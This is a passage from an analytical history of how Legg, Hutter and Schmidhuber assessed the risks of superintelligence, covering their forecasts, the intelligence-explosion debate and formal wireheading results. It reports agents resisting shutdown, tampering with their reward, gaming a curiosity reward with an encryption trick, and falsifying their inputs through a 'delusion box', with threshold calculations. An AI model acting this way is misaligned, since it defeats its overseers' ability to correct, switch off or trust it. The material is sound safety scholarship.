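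Omohundro's argument supplies the step that Legg left out, although how far it applies to real machines is disputed. The Singularity Institute had a stronger version, but Goertzel (2010) wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had seen no clear logical argument for it anywhere and had to construct one himself. His version began with the claim that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably have a "hard takeoff", becoming vastly more capable very quickly.

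Legg came closer to describing a catastrophe in a talk at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. According to a blogger's report, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), he called it the Halloween Scenario. In this scenario, by the early 2020s, desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations per second, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results on ordinary computers and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster, and a nearly human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent. Nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a machine friendly.

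This explains how a superintelligence might arrive before anyone was ready for it, but still not why it would harm people. Legg was not alone in leaving this out, and the omission persisted. Fortune (2025) reported that a 145-page Google DeepMind safety paper, co-authored by Legg, did not say specifically how AGI might cause human extinction.

### The 2011 interview

In 2011 Legg answered written questions about the risks of AI. He gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no catastrophe interrupted progress.

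The interviewer also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought that humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would play a part, but he distinguished sharply between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

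Legg's range applies only if the AI is badly made, so the overall risk also depends on how likely that is. If the chance of making it badly were one in five, the risk from that source would be between 1% and 10%. The range is so wide that it mainly expresses uncertainty, but even the lower end is a high probability for the death of everyone.

Legg thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely. He expected that if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, it would do so efficiently. He again did not say why a machine would make that decision.

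Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century to humanity's survival, with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He was less definite about the speed of an intelligence explosion. He expected the people who understood a human-level machine to scale it up first, and thought it would then probably improve itself. This self-improvement might be very fast, or it might be impossible, because even the best algorithms might gain less and less from additional computing power.

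When the interviewer asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building it, Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, let alone on how a human-level machine would work, and he doubted they could make something safe without understanding it. He thought they could usefully study some theoretical questions, but he expected an abstract analysis to be "very shaky".

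In his 2008 thesis Legg had argued that people must prepare early because late preparation would fail, but by now he doubted that early preparation could achieve much. The two claims are compatible, and together they make the outlook worse, because the time in which useful safety work is possible may be short. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had a similar doubt. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, he said that new tools for thinking about intelligence might well make the Singularity Institute's work irrelevant before AGI arrived. He took this as a reason to question the value of the work, while Legg wanted much more money spent on the risks.

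Legg did not think money was the main problem, however, and he warned that simply spending more might make things worse. He expected the study of AGI risks to remain on the fringe until people believed that human-level AI might arrive within their lifetimes. But by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, he thought, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

### His forecasts and their record

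For ten years from 1999, Legg predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he replaced that single year with a range (Legg, 2009).

| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely year 2025, average 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
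| 2011 interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| End of 2011 | Human-level AGI | Most likely year 2025, average 2028 |
| End of 2011 | "Proto-AGI" with basic sight, hearing, movement and language | Within eight years |
| Latest statement | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| Latest statement | "Full AGI" | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

He gave two main reasons in 2009. Supercomputers had been getting faster at an exponential rate for decades, and he expected them to reach 10^18 operations per second by 2020. He therefore thought computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle and the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He was also encouraged by neuroscience, which was showing that the brain learns from reward in much the same way as some existing programs. The neocortex was the hard part, and he guessed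 researchers would have learning systems powerful enough to do its job within ten years.

In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of such a narrow range when most people with similar knowledge would disagree. He named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who thought the estimates were far off. Legg answered that few people followed both fields with AGI in mind and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased. He wrote of Tenenbaum, "Let's hope that he's right." A later study of such forecasts supported Shulman's point and led the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) to recommend treating any predicted date with great skepticism and widening the range.

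Legg's own answers show how uncertain his range of dates was. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of later dates. A curve of this kind that starts in 2012, with a most likely year of 2025 and an average of 2028, gives less than a 1% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2050. In the interview the same year he had put that chance at 10%, though the middle of his forecast was the same.

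Some of his shorter-term predictions can now be checked. A supercomputer first reached 10^18 operations per second on the standard benchmark in 2022, two years later than he expected. In the same year DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could play video games, describe images, hold a simple conversation and control a robot arm. It comes close to his "proto-AGI", although it could not process sound and arrived more than two years after his deadline. His prediction that nobody would have a practical theory of friendly AI by the early 2020s was correct.

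Legg's main forecast can't be judged yet. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave the same year and the same 50% as in 2011. Fortune wrote that 2028 had been his median for decades, a slight overstatement, since he was still predicting 2025 until 2009.

Legg's definition of human-level AI has changed. In 2011 he called "human level" a rather vague term, because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. He now defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can achieve, including new scientific theories and symphonies. His forecast has hardly moved since 2009 if "human level" meant minimal AGI, but if it meant full AGI, the midpoint is now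 later, between 2031 and 2034.

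## Hutter on whether intelligence can explode

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked what would count as an intelligence explosion. He was replying to a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that people will build human-level AI within centuries unless something prevents it, and that some decades later there would be machines as far beyond the cleverest person as a person is beyond a mouse. Hutter agreed with essentially all of this. But Chalmers had avoided defining intelligence. He had argued only that many abilities go along with it, and that if those abilities explode, intelligence may too. Hutter thought this left open what a society of such machines would be like and whether anybody would notice the explosion.

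Hutter worked with a simplified case, a world simulated on computers and inhabited by software minds, perhaps scans of human brains, that are clever enough to design the next generation of minds and machines. He calls these minds insiders and the ordinary people who watch them outsiders.

### Speed without intelligence

Hutter distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, a rapid growth in computing power. He took the argument for a speed explosion from Solomonoff, using Yudkowsky's version. In it, computers double in speed every two years because researchers need that long to design better ones. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling still takes two years of their own time, but outsiders see it take two years, then one year, then six months, then three. These intervals never add up to more than four years.

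| Doublings so far | Time passed outside | Time passed inside | Speed of the insiders | Length of one outside day for an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 day |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 | 2 days |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 years | 4 | 4 days |
| 4 | 3 years 9 months | 8 years | 16 | 16 days |
| 10 | 34 hours short of 4 years | 20 years | 1,024 | 2.8 years |
| 20 | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 40 years | 1,048,576 | about 2,900 years |

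Hutter expected the laws of physics to stop the series before it became infinite. He thought turning the whole planet into the best possible computers would still come reasonably close.

Now suppose the faster computers speed up everything in the simulated world equally, both the minds and their surroundings. The insiders become no cleverer, however fast the computers get, and inventions that took them forty years still take forty years of their own time. If they have a window on the real world, they see it slow down. Outsiders would seem slower, Hutter wrote, "but not dumber". After ten doublings in speed, a sentence that an outsider speaks in five seconds lasts nearly an hour and a half for the insiders.

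The extra computing power could instead run more minds. Then no individual gets faster or smarter, although the society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter was cautious about this because he saw no clear link between the quality of a decision and the number of people who take part in it. He found an intelligence explosion implausible on unchanged hardware, even with better algorithms. He gave little argument for this, and it is a large claim because a Gödel machine is meant to improve through better software on the same hardware.

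If only the minds speed up, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, up to some limit on how much they can learn by thinking about limited information. If only the surroundings speed up, a mind receives more information for each decision but has less time to consider it. Hutter concluded that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

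In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers agreed that the boundary is hard to draw. He suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which counts as "intelligence". He also thought that speed alone could put a being at least as far above people as people are above dogs, if it achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. The distinction between speed and intelligence would hardly matter to people living alongside such a being.

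### The view from outside

What outsiders see depends on where the computing power comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. Outsiders could at first record events inside and replay them slowly, falling further and further behind, but eventually their recording equipment would be too slow. They might not even recognize what they were recording, because the insiders have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Any pattern left in it could be used to compress it further. Connecting human brains to the machines would help only for a while. A brain has a limited capacity, so the artificial part would grow until the biological part was superfluous.

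In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers of the same efficiency. Outsiders then compete with the machines for resources, and Hutter thought they would probably have to flee. Soon the expansion would be too fast to escape, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence". He called the inward explosion interesting and the outward one a threat.

The inward and outward explosions were both already under way in 2012, as factories made computers that were faster and more numerous. Hutter observed that people had recently turned from exploring new territory to exploring virtual worlds, partly because only the deep sea and space are left to explore, and exploring them is expensive. An inward explosion ends when matter can compute no faster, and an outward one ends when all accessible matter is used up.

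Chalmers thought that both insiders and outsiders would notice more than Hutter allowed. Even an inward explosion would probably affect the outside world, and an outward one might include a brief period of contact or else "sudden death". Insiders could probably compare themselves with some process that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. He agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole explosion.

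### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Hutter used the Legg–Hutter measure to ask whether there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be. There would be one in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, because a child can learn a perfect strategy and no amount of computing power improves on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but that takes so much computation that players can only get closer to it.

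The real world may be like chess. AIXI has the highest possible score on the measure, and no computer can run AIXI, so machines can approach the maximum without reaching it. Changing the scale can make this approach look like an explosion. If perfect play scores 1, programs that score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 approach it in smaller and smaller steps. On the scale 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and perfect play has an infinite score. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.999 is hardly better than one that scores 0.998.

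However, the ceiling comes partly from the definition. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in every environment at 1, so no agent's score could grow without limit, whatever it could do. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's top ranking depends on the choice of reference machine, which weakens the 2012 paper's description of the measure as objective and unbiased.

An upper limit on intelligence would also be little comfort to people if they were far below it. Hutter doubted that humans are already close to the best possible at achieving goals, but could not rule it out. He pointed out that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and saw no good reason for the progression to stop at humans. He added that even near the limit, a tiny advantage might decide which agent survives, as a split second can decide a race.

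The economist Robin Hanson, who had also replied to Chalmers, thought Hutter's reply was the best of the others. In *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson read Hutter as unsure whether a mind could be much more intelligent than a human one, as opposed to faster. That is accurate but makes Hutter sound more sceptical than he was. Hutter considered much more intelligent machines plausible, but said it was unclear whether their arrival would deserve the name "explosion". Chalmers counted Hutter and Schmidhuber among only four commentators who wholeheartedly expected an explosion.

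Neither Hutter nor the other commentators discussed the premise that Chalmers thought might decide the matter, that a given gain in intelligence produces an equal gain in the intelligence of the machines one can design. This is close to the premise Good left unstated. A ceiling far above human level would allow an explosion only if gains of this kind continued most of the way up.

### Competition and cheap copies

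Hutter also asked what the insiders would want. The first designers could give them many different goals, "but ultimately we will lose control", he wrote, because the machines would build further machines. He expected selection to take over from design. Minds that try to acquire computing power get more of it, spread and replace the others, even if nobody designed them to be greedy. Suppose that one mind in a thousand seeks computing power, that its kind doubles every year, and that the other 999 minds do not multiply. After ten years its descendants are just over half the population, and after twenty they are 99.9% of it.

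Hutter thought such a world would be "neither heaven nor hell", since the winners would enjoy the contest and the losers would hate it. Competitors would limit their hostility only where doing so benefited them, just as trade has largely replaced war because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. He mentioned alternatives, such as a powerful single government that ends privacy and most freedom, or a world with only one mind, but set them aside.

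Software minds would also be as easy to copy as any other file. Hutter expected this to reduce the value of life, which he thought people value partly because it is expensive to replace. Machines had made physical labour cheaper, and he predicted that governments would stop paying his salary once a digital copy of him could do the same research almost for free. A mind with a backup from yesterday might do something fun but deadly, because it would lose only a day. He also suggested that it may be ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or even kill AIs if there are plenty of them or they have backups.

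This last step is weak. Even if the prediction that people will value copied minds less is correct, it does not follow that they will be right to. Hutter believed that any sufficiently intelligent machine is conscious and that a copied mind keeps its identity. A backup makes up for the loss of a day, but it does not help a mind that was never backed up.

### How he rated the dangers to people

Hutter thought the outward explosion would be worst for people, who would lose a contest for resources and be unable to escape. He also expected them to lose control over the machines' goals, play a diminishing role in industry, and soon find the new society incomprehensible. Well before any of that, the value of an individual life would fall, "with drastic consequences".

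He gave no probability for any of these, but he wrote that this century might see a technological explosion deserving the name singularity, and that it might already be unavoidable. He argued that market forces are hard to resist, as the slow progress of climate change talks shows. He considered a lack of will the most likely obstacle to a singularity, though not a very likely one. The paper's closing predictions leave out the threat to outsiders and mention them only as people unable to perceive what is happening.

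The paper also omits the two dangers that most worried other writers at the time, a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal and people who use a powerful machine against others. Hutter did not discuss how to prevent any of the outcomes he described. He deliberately left out whether they were desirable, because he thought this was subjective and was not sure how much choice people have. He suggested that a possible universal value is the long-term survival of at least one conscious species, not necessarily ours, that appreciates its universe.

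Two of Hutter's arguments are more alarming together than he made them sound. If selection favours minds that want computing power, and an inward explosion eventually reaches a physical limit, then those minds can get more only by expanding outward.

Hanson disagreed. Farming societies changed faster than foragers could follow, and industrial cities faster than farmers could, but there was never a sharp boundary at which understanding became impossible. Farmers quickly displaced foragers from land they could farm. Industry needed much less land, and farming has continued alongside it through many doublings of industrial output. If land is not central to a machine economy, Hanson saw no reason to expect the old uses of land to disappear quickly.

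The comparison is reassuring only if time is measured in doublings rather than years. Hutter's paper cites Hanson's own estimate that an economy of superhuman machines might double every month or even every week. A hundred doublings would take about eight years at the monthly rate and about two at the weekly rate. One of Hanson's readers also doubted that machines would leave the land alone, since they could use its surface to generate power and shed heat.

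### Later statements, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 Hutter had taken up the danger he passed over in 2012. That November he gave a talk, "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), which the encyclopedia article *Marcus Hutter* describes as a keynote at the first AI safety workshop in Sydney. In the abstract, which appears in his publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, he wrote that very intelligent agents would presumably pursue whatever goals they have, which makes them a "potential hazard" unless their goals match human ones.

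The forum thread *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* includes a transcript of Hutter speaking to an audience. He said that if a scientific subject cannot be put into equations, something may be wrong with it, and he left aside economic and political risks. He warned that a small error in safety research can cause a catastrophic failure. The remedies he described change the agent's design and draw on theorems he had proved with students and colleagues. An agent can assume the worst about untested actions and refer risky decisions to a human mentor. It can be so short-sighted that it cares about nothing after the operator opens the door. Or it can receive only negative rewards, so that it prefers to switch itself off if it is powerful enough to do so. But such an agent might still have a reason to overpower anyone who would switch it on again.

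Hutter had also changed his view of wireheading, which he compared to drug addiction. In 2012 he asked whether AIXI would hack its own reward system and answered "likely no", since an addict dies early and collects little total reward. In 2024 he presented reward tampering as a leading example of what can go wrong. According to the person who started the thread, he cited a theorem that an unconstrained agent would inevitably tamper, and invited ambitious doctoral students to settle a conjecture that such an agent would go on protecting itself and acquiring resources afterwards. If true, the conjecture would remove his earlier objection, because an addict that looks after itself doesn't die early. It also returns to the 2012 paper's competition for resources, but with a single agent and no selection. The poster hoped instead that the agent would alter itself until it needed almost nothing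 and in effect stopped.

Hutter also told the Sydney audience that people might want to keep a superintelligent system safe for its own sake if it became conscious, whereas in 2012 he had thought that killing AIs might be acceptable.

His other work from these years is more optimistic. In April 2024 he and Michael Cohen published a report, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, about systems trained to copy what people do. The abstract for his November 2025 lecture at AIML, a machine-learning institute in Adelaide, describes AIXI as a theory of superintelligence and mentions no hazards (AIML, 2025).

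In 2026 he published *Job-Less Utopia*, a book on the economics of AGI. The forum post *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter* quotes the sales description, which promises thirteen theses in support of "Post-Labor Prosperity". One is that new jobs will no longer make up for those that machines take. Others concern capital that replicates itself and a way around the shortage of land. Hanson had doubted that people and machines would compete for land. The book's wording may not always be Hutter's own. One reader, who wanted a "non-doomer" account of the future, complains in a review that AI wrote nearly every sentence. Hutter acknowledged that the language model Claude had polished his English, and said that he had reviewed all of the text critically.

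Hutter has therefore changed his view mainly about where the danger comes from. In 2012 he saw it in competition among many machines, which he described as an observer and perhaps thought nobody could stop. By 2024 he saw it in the goals of a single agent, which a designer can influence. He has become more willing to call superintelligence hazardous and to work on remedies, but the book suggests that he expects a society with AGI to prosper. A 2026 report on superintelligence by Genewein, Hutter and colleagues cites both the 2012 paper and the book.

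## Schmidhuber's case against fear of superintelligence

Schmidhuber expects machines to overtake people at least as firmly as Hutter does, and he doubts that anyone can prevent it. He still tells people not to be afraid. He has made his case piecemeal, in essays and interviews from 2006 to 2025, and it comes to roughly this:

1. Within decades, machines will be far more capable than people, and nobody can stop this.
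2. They will set their own goals, and curiosity will drive them.
3. They will take most interest in one another and in space, where most of the resources are.
4. They will also want to understand life and the civilization that produced them, so they will protect life.
5. In the meantime, the market favours friendly AI, and nuclear weapons are the greater danger.

The third and fourth steps appear in his interviews from 2017 onwards. His answers in 2011 were much less comforting.

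### History converging on 2040

Schmidhuber bases the first step partly on a pattern in history. In his 2006 essay *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he lists major events, each half as far as the one before from a final date he calls Omega. He measures time in lifetimes of 80 years and sets Omega at 2040. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before Omega, hunters invented the bow 256 lifetimes before, and agriculture began 128 lifetimes before. The World Wide Web falls half a lifetime before Omega. In *2006*, a conference essay on the history of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) asks whether practical Gödel machines will start a "runaway evolution" of self-improving "superminds" about a decade before Omega.

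He also raised the best objections himself. He was born in 1963 and wanted to witness Omega, so he might have picked the events that suited him. A historian in 1525 could have found the same pattern in the printing press (about 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted the end of history for about 1540. People may also remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Despite these doubts, he returned to the idea in a later talk, starting with the Big Bang and repeatedly dividing the interval by four. After fifteen divisions 13 years remain, a point he placed at about 2030.

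His other argument, that computing keeps getting cheaper, holds up better. In the 2007 essay he expected computers to become about 1,000 times faster per decade, and estimated that supercomputers had 1% of a brain's raw computing power. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, from April 2017, he gave a slower rate, saying that computing became ten times cheaper every five years. Even at that rate, by his estimate, a supercomputer in 2031 would have the computing power of a thousand brains. This does not show whether the software will keep up, though he was convinced it would.

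### His answers in 2011

*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011) contains Schmidhuber's answers to much the same questions that Legg answered that year. The interview appeared on 15 June on LessWrong, a discussion site founded by Yudkowsky. When asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe people out, Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months." He gave no figure for any longer period, whereas Legg had guessed between 5% and 50% for the first year after human-level AI.

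Schmidhuber thought it very likely that, within the next few decades, a machine of human level or below could make itself massively superhuman in hours or days. His main reason, which one reader called "Schmidhubristic", was that some of his own group's work, including the Gödel machine, seemed "almost there".

He also wrote that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes practical code for a self-improving machine that accepts any goal, many users will give it different goals, some of which conflict with human ones. The laws of physics and the supply of resources will then determine which goals help machines to multiply, and the survivors, he wrote, will define in hindsight which values are good.

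Hutter published nearly the same argument about selection a year later. The argument offers people no protection, and readers of *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* immediately saw problems in it. One was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded that nobody should publish such a recipe. The interviewer offered to send him a follow-up question, but another reader warned that criticism from laymen might put him off the subject, and the question seems never to have reached him. A different reader pointed out that if one machine could become vastly superior within days, it might have no rivals left to compete with.

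Schmidhuber still expects many AIs. Scarfe (2025), in *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, a January 2025 podcast of the second half of an earlier interview, summarises him as calling a single, monolithic superintelligence unrealistic. He expects AIs with different goals to compete and collaborate intensely. Rivalry among AIs helps people only if some of the AIs aim to help them, so his argument depends on the AIs' goals.

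### A reward for compression

Schmidhuber has worked on curious machines since 1990. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps trying to compress the record. Any regularity it discovers shortens the record, and the agent receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. A record that is already short brings no reward unless the agent shortens it further. A learning program chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

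Suppose that each recording contains 1,000 bits before compression:

| What the agent watches | Bits needed at first | Bits needed after study | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Falling apples, first recording | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Falling apples, second recording | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The agent learns nothing from the dark room, which it could predict from the start, or from the noise, which has no pattern to find. It discovers the law of gravity from the first recording of apples. Writing down the law takes 100 bits, and encoding what the law fails to predict takes 200 more. The second recording brings no reward because the agent already knows the law. Apples become interesting again only if the agent can find a better theory, as Einstein did.

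This defines a drive that a designer could install, but it doesn't show that superintelligent machines will have one. Schmidhuber argues that every intelligent system with goals should want to compress its past observations, because whatever explains the past usually helps to predict the future. Curiosity is then a means to other ends. The 2008 paper also treats it this way, describing the real goal of many systems as solving problems set from outside and recommending built-in curiosity to save computing time when outside rewards are rare. It explicitly ignores the possibility that curiosity does harm. A machine that is curious for this reason would study people only as far as that served its other goals.

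Even a machine that cared only about learning would have a reason to resist being switched off. According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), which presents an earlier version of the theory, an optimal agent seeks as much compression progress as it can expect before its death. In the 2007 essay on AI's history, Schmidhuber noted that an agent that maximizes reward over its remaining life also takes into account the possibility of extending that life.

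Yudkowsky raised a different problem when Schmidhuber presented compression progress as a goal for AI at the 2009 Singularity Summit. By Yudkowsky's later account, he objected that a machine could build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of bits with a secret key and later reveals the key. A million-bit stream that looked like noise would then shrink to a few hundred bits, so the machine would collect a reward of nearly a million and could start again with a new key. This would yield far more reward than physics, with no need for people or art. Schmidhuber's answers on LessWrong two years later do not mention the objection, and the 2008 definition of the reward doesn't seem to exclude the trick. A designer could try to forbid such devices, but would then be choosing the machine's values by hand, which curiosity was supposed to make unnecessary.

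### Whether interest protects people

Schmidhuber expected machines smarter than people within two decades in a 2017 interview from Berlin, The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. In an undated talk, excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he says they will be interested in people because AI scientists, like human ones, will want to know how they emerged from the civilization that began with farming some 13,000 years ago. Scarfe's summary goes further than either source and describes the machines as "motivated to protect life rather than harm it".

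The step from interest to protection is the weakest in the argument. In the 2008 theory, a curious agent gets bored with whatever it can already compress, and a more capable agent gets bored sooner. It also stores everything, so it could satisfy its curiosity about civilization's origins by studying recordings of people after they were gone, much as historians study Rome without any living Romans. The agent also chooses its own experiments, and just as biologists who are fascinated by mice experiment on them, it might learn more from experimenting on people than from leaving them in peace.

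A better version of the argument is that people keep producing new languages, inventions and music, and nobody can restore a culture after destroying it, so a machine that values learning would have a reason to preserve them. But it would have to weigh this against other uses of the same land and energy. According to Schmidhuber's 2008 paper, an agent loses interest in something when making it compressible takes more resources than making other things compressible. People would therefore be safe as long as they were the best thing to study for the resources required.

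Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, suggests that designers should make superintelligent systems care about people as a mother cares for her baby (Zhao 2025). He regards mother and baby as the only example of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent, and one that took a great deal of evolution to produce. If he is right, designers have to build in care, whereas Schmidhuber's argument treats it as a by-product of curiosity.

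### Whether the machines would leave

In a June 2017 speech at a United Nations summit, reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), Schmidhuber said that AIs would realize that most resources lie in space, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Starting this century, they would expand "in a way where humans cannot follow", travelling by radio, and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from the same year, he expected superintelligent machines to be mostly interested in one another. He compared people to ants, saying that humans do not kill ants just for being less intelligent.

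The figure for sunlight partly supports Schmidhuber. Once machines can collect the energy of a whole star, sparing Earth would take less than a billionth of their supply, so even a slight interest in people would be reason enough to do it. A machine with no such interest would still have no reason to give up that energy. Schmidhuber expects the machines to capture the sunlight that now escapes into space, but if they surrounded the Sun with collectors, they would have to leave a gap for Earth on purpose.

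His argument is harder to defend for the period before the machines have any industry in space, when Earth provides all the metal, power and factories they need to build rockets and transmitters. Machines could also expand into space without leaving Earth, just as Europeans settled the Americas without giving up Europe. And if selection works as Schmidhuber described it in 2011, machines that hold back on Earth will grow more slowly at first than those that don't.

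His comparison with ants has the same weakness. According to Stino in *Wenn die Maschine sich selbst verbessert*, Connor Leahy, the head of the campaign group Control AI, uses it to argue the opposite, since a construction company that needs a car park flattens an anthill without hating the ants. Yudkowsky had made the same point by 2008, and the paperclip example also rests on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that he expects human extinction by default because the machines could pursue their goals better without people.

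Ants have nonetheless survived the car parks, though some nests have not. This gives Schmidhuber some support, but ants need little and live almost everywhere, while eight billion people need farmland and a stable climate. Many larger animals fared worse than ants when people took over their land. Schmidhuber's remarks address the fear of machines hostile to people, but his only answer to the fear of indifferent machines is that they will find what they need elsewhere.

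### Friendly products and old weapons

By 2023, when public figures were signing open letters about the dangers of AI, Schmidhuber was focusing more on the present. In *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a podcast interview recorded that June, he said some of the people who wrote such letters were "just seeking attention". He thought that AI could not be stopped but could be channelled, and that there was a "tremendous bias" towards AI that is good for humans. In a 2025 summary, Scarfe called this commercial pressure for friendly AI.

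Companies do have to please their customers, but this pressure works only while AI is a product, and Schmidhuber himself expects that to be temporary. In the undated talk he predicts that the tools will become smarter until they "weren't tools any longer" and have goals of their own, and at that point customers can't return them. The pressure also favours whatever the buyer wants, even when the buyer is an army.

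Schmidhuber's former student Sepp Hochreiter also dismisses the fear of extinction, but for a different reason. In *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*, a 2026 interview with the Austrian magazine trend, he says that AI has no will of its own and does only what people have taught it. Schmidhuber thinks that AIs will have their own goals, but expects those goals to be harmless. Neither argument would hold if AIs developed harmful goals of their own.

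In the 2023 interview, Schmidhuber said he was "much more worried" about nuclear weapons, a sixty-year-old technology that could wipe out civilization within two hours without any AI. Because nuclear weapons exist and superintelligence does not, this is a fair argument about where to direct attention now, but it doesn't make the later danger any smaller. Schmidhuber also expects future machines to set their own goals and spread, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

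### Where he and Legg part

In 2011 Legg was doubtful about provably friendly AI because nobody yet understood intelligence well enough. Schmidhuber thought that even a successful proof would not help, because other people would build machines with other goals. Schmidhuber's reason is in some ways gloomier, since more research could remove the obstacle Legg saw but not the one Schmidhuber saw. Yet Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest risk to human survival, while Schmidhuber said only that its risks were less predictable than those of other technologies.

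Schmidhuber and Legg differ partly in their values. Schmidhuber told the United Nations summit that people would not remain "the crown of creation", but that they could find beauty in being part of a grander process. He compared the change to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago and called it a privilege to witness. In *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a Nomad Magazine interview from about 2023, he says that human beings will become less important. Someone who shares this view can accept a future in which almost all intelligence is artificial, even if they are unsure that people will do well in it. Legg's warnings assume that humanity's survival matters more than Schmidhuber's view implies.

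## Proofs about how universal agents go wrong

Schmidhuber expects superintelligent machines to want mostly harmless things, and Legg did not explain in his early warnings why a machine would want harmful ones. From 2011 a small group of theorists looked for answers in the mathematics of AIXI. They gave idealized agents abilities that a real machine would probably have, such as control over its own sensors or code, and worked out what the best possible agent would do with them. Hutter co-wrote most of the papers, and Legg co-wrote one. Some of the results are theorems, and others are arguments that rest on assumptions about advanced agents.

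### The delusion box

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would neglect food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Wireheading takes its name from such experiments. Yudkowsky had argued early on that AIXI would find a way to control its own reward channel, according to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*. In 2011 Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau, who worked in Paris, modelled this formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

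Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs whatever program the agent gives it. Each action therefore has two parts, an instruction to the world and a program for the box. The program can pass on the world's observations unchanged or replace them. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to think so. They compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but want different things:

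| Agent | What it wants | Does it falsify its inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The highest total reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Yes, it sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | To observe that it has reached a goal, as soon as possible | Yes, it writes the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Yes, it feeds itself a predictable sequence |
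| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because it learns little from inputs it wrote itself |

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent such as AIXI expects an average reward of r per step if it behaves as intended, and believes with probability P that there is a box that delivers a reward of 1 every time. Using the box is worth at least P per step on average, and leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67% for an agent that averages 0.5 by behaving as intended, and 91% for one that averages 0.9.

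The goal-seeking agent needs far less evidence. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if it can reach the goal in ten steps by working and in three by faking the observations, a 1/128 probability that faking will succeed is enough for it to choose faking.

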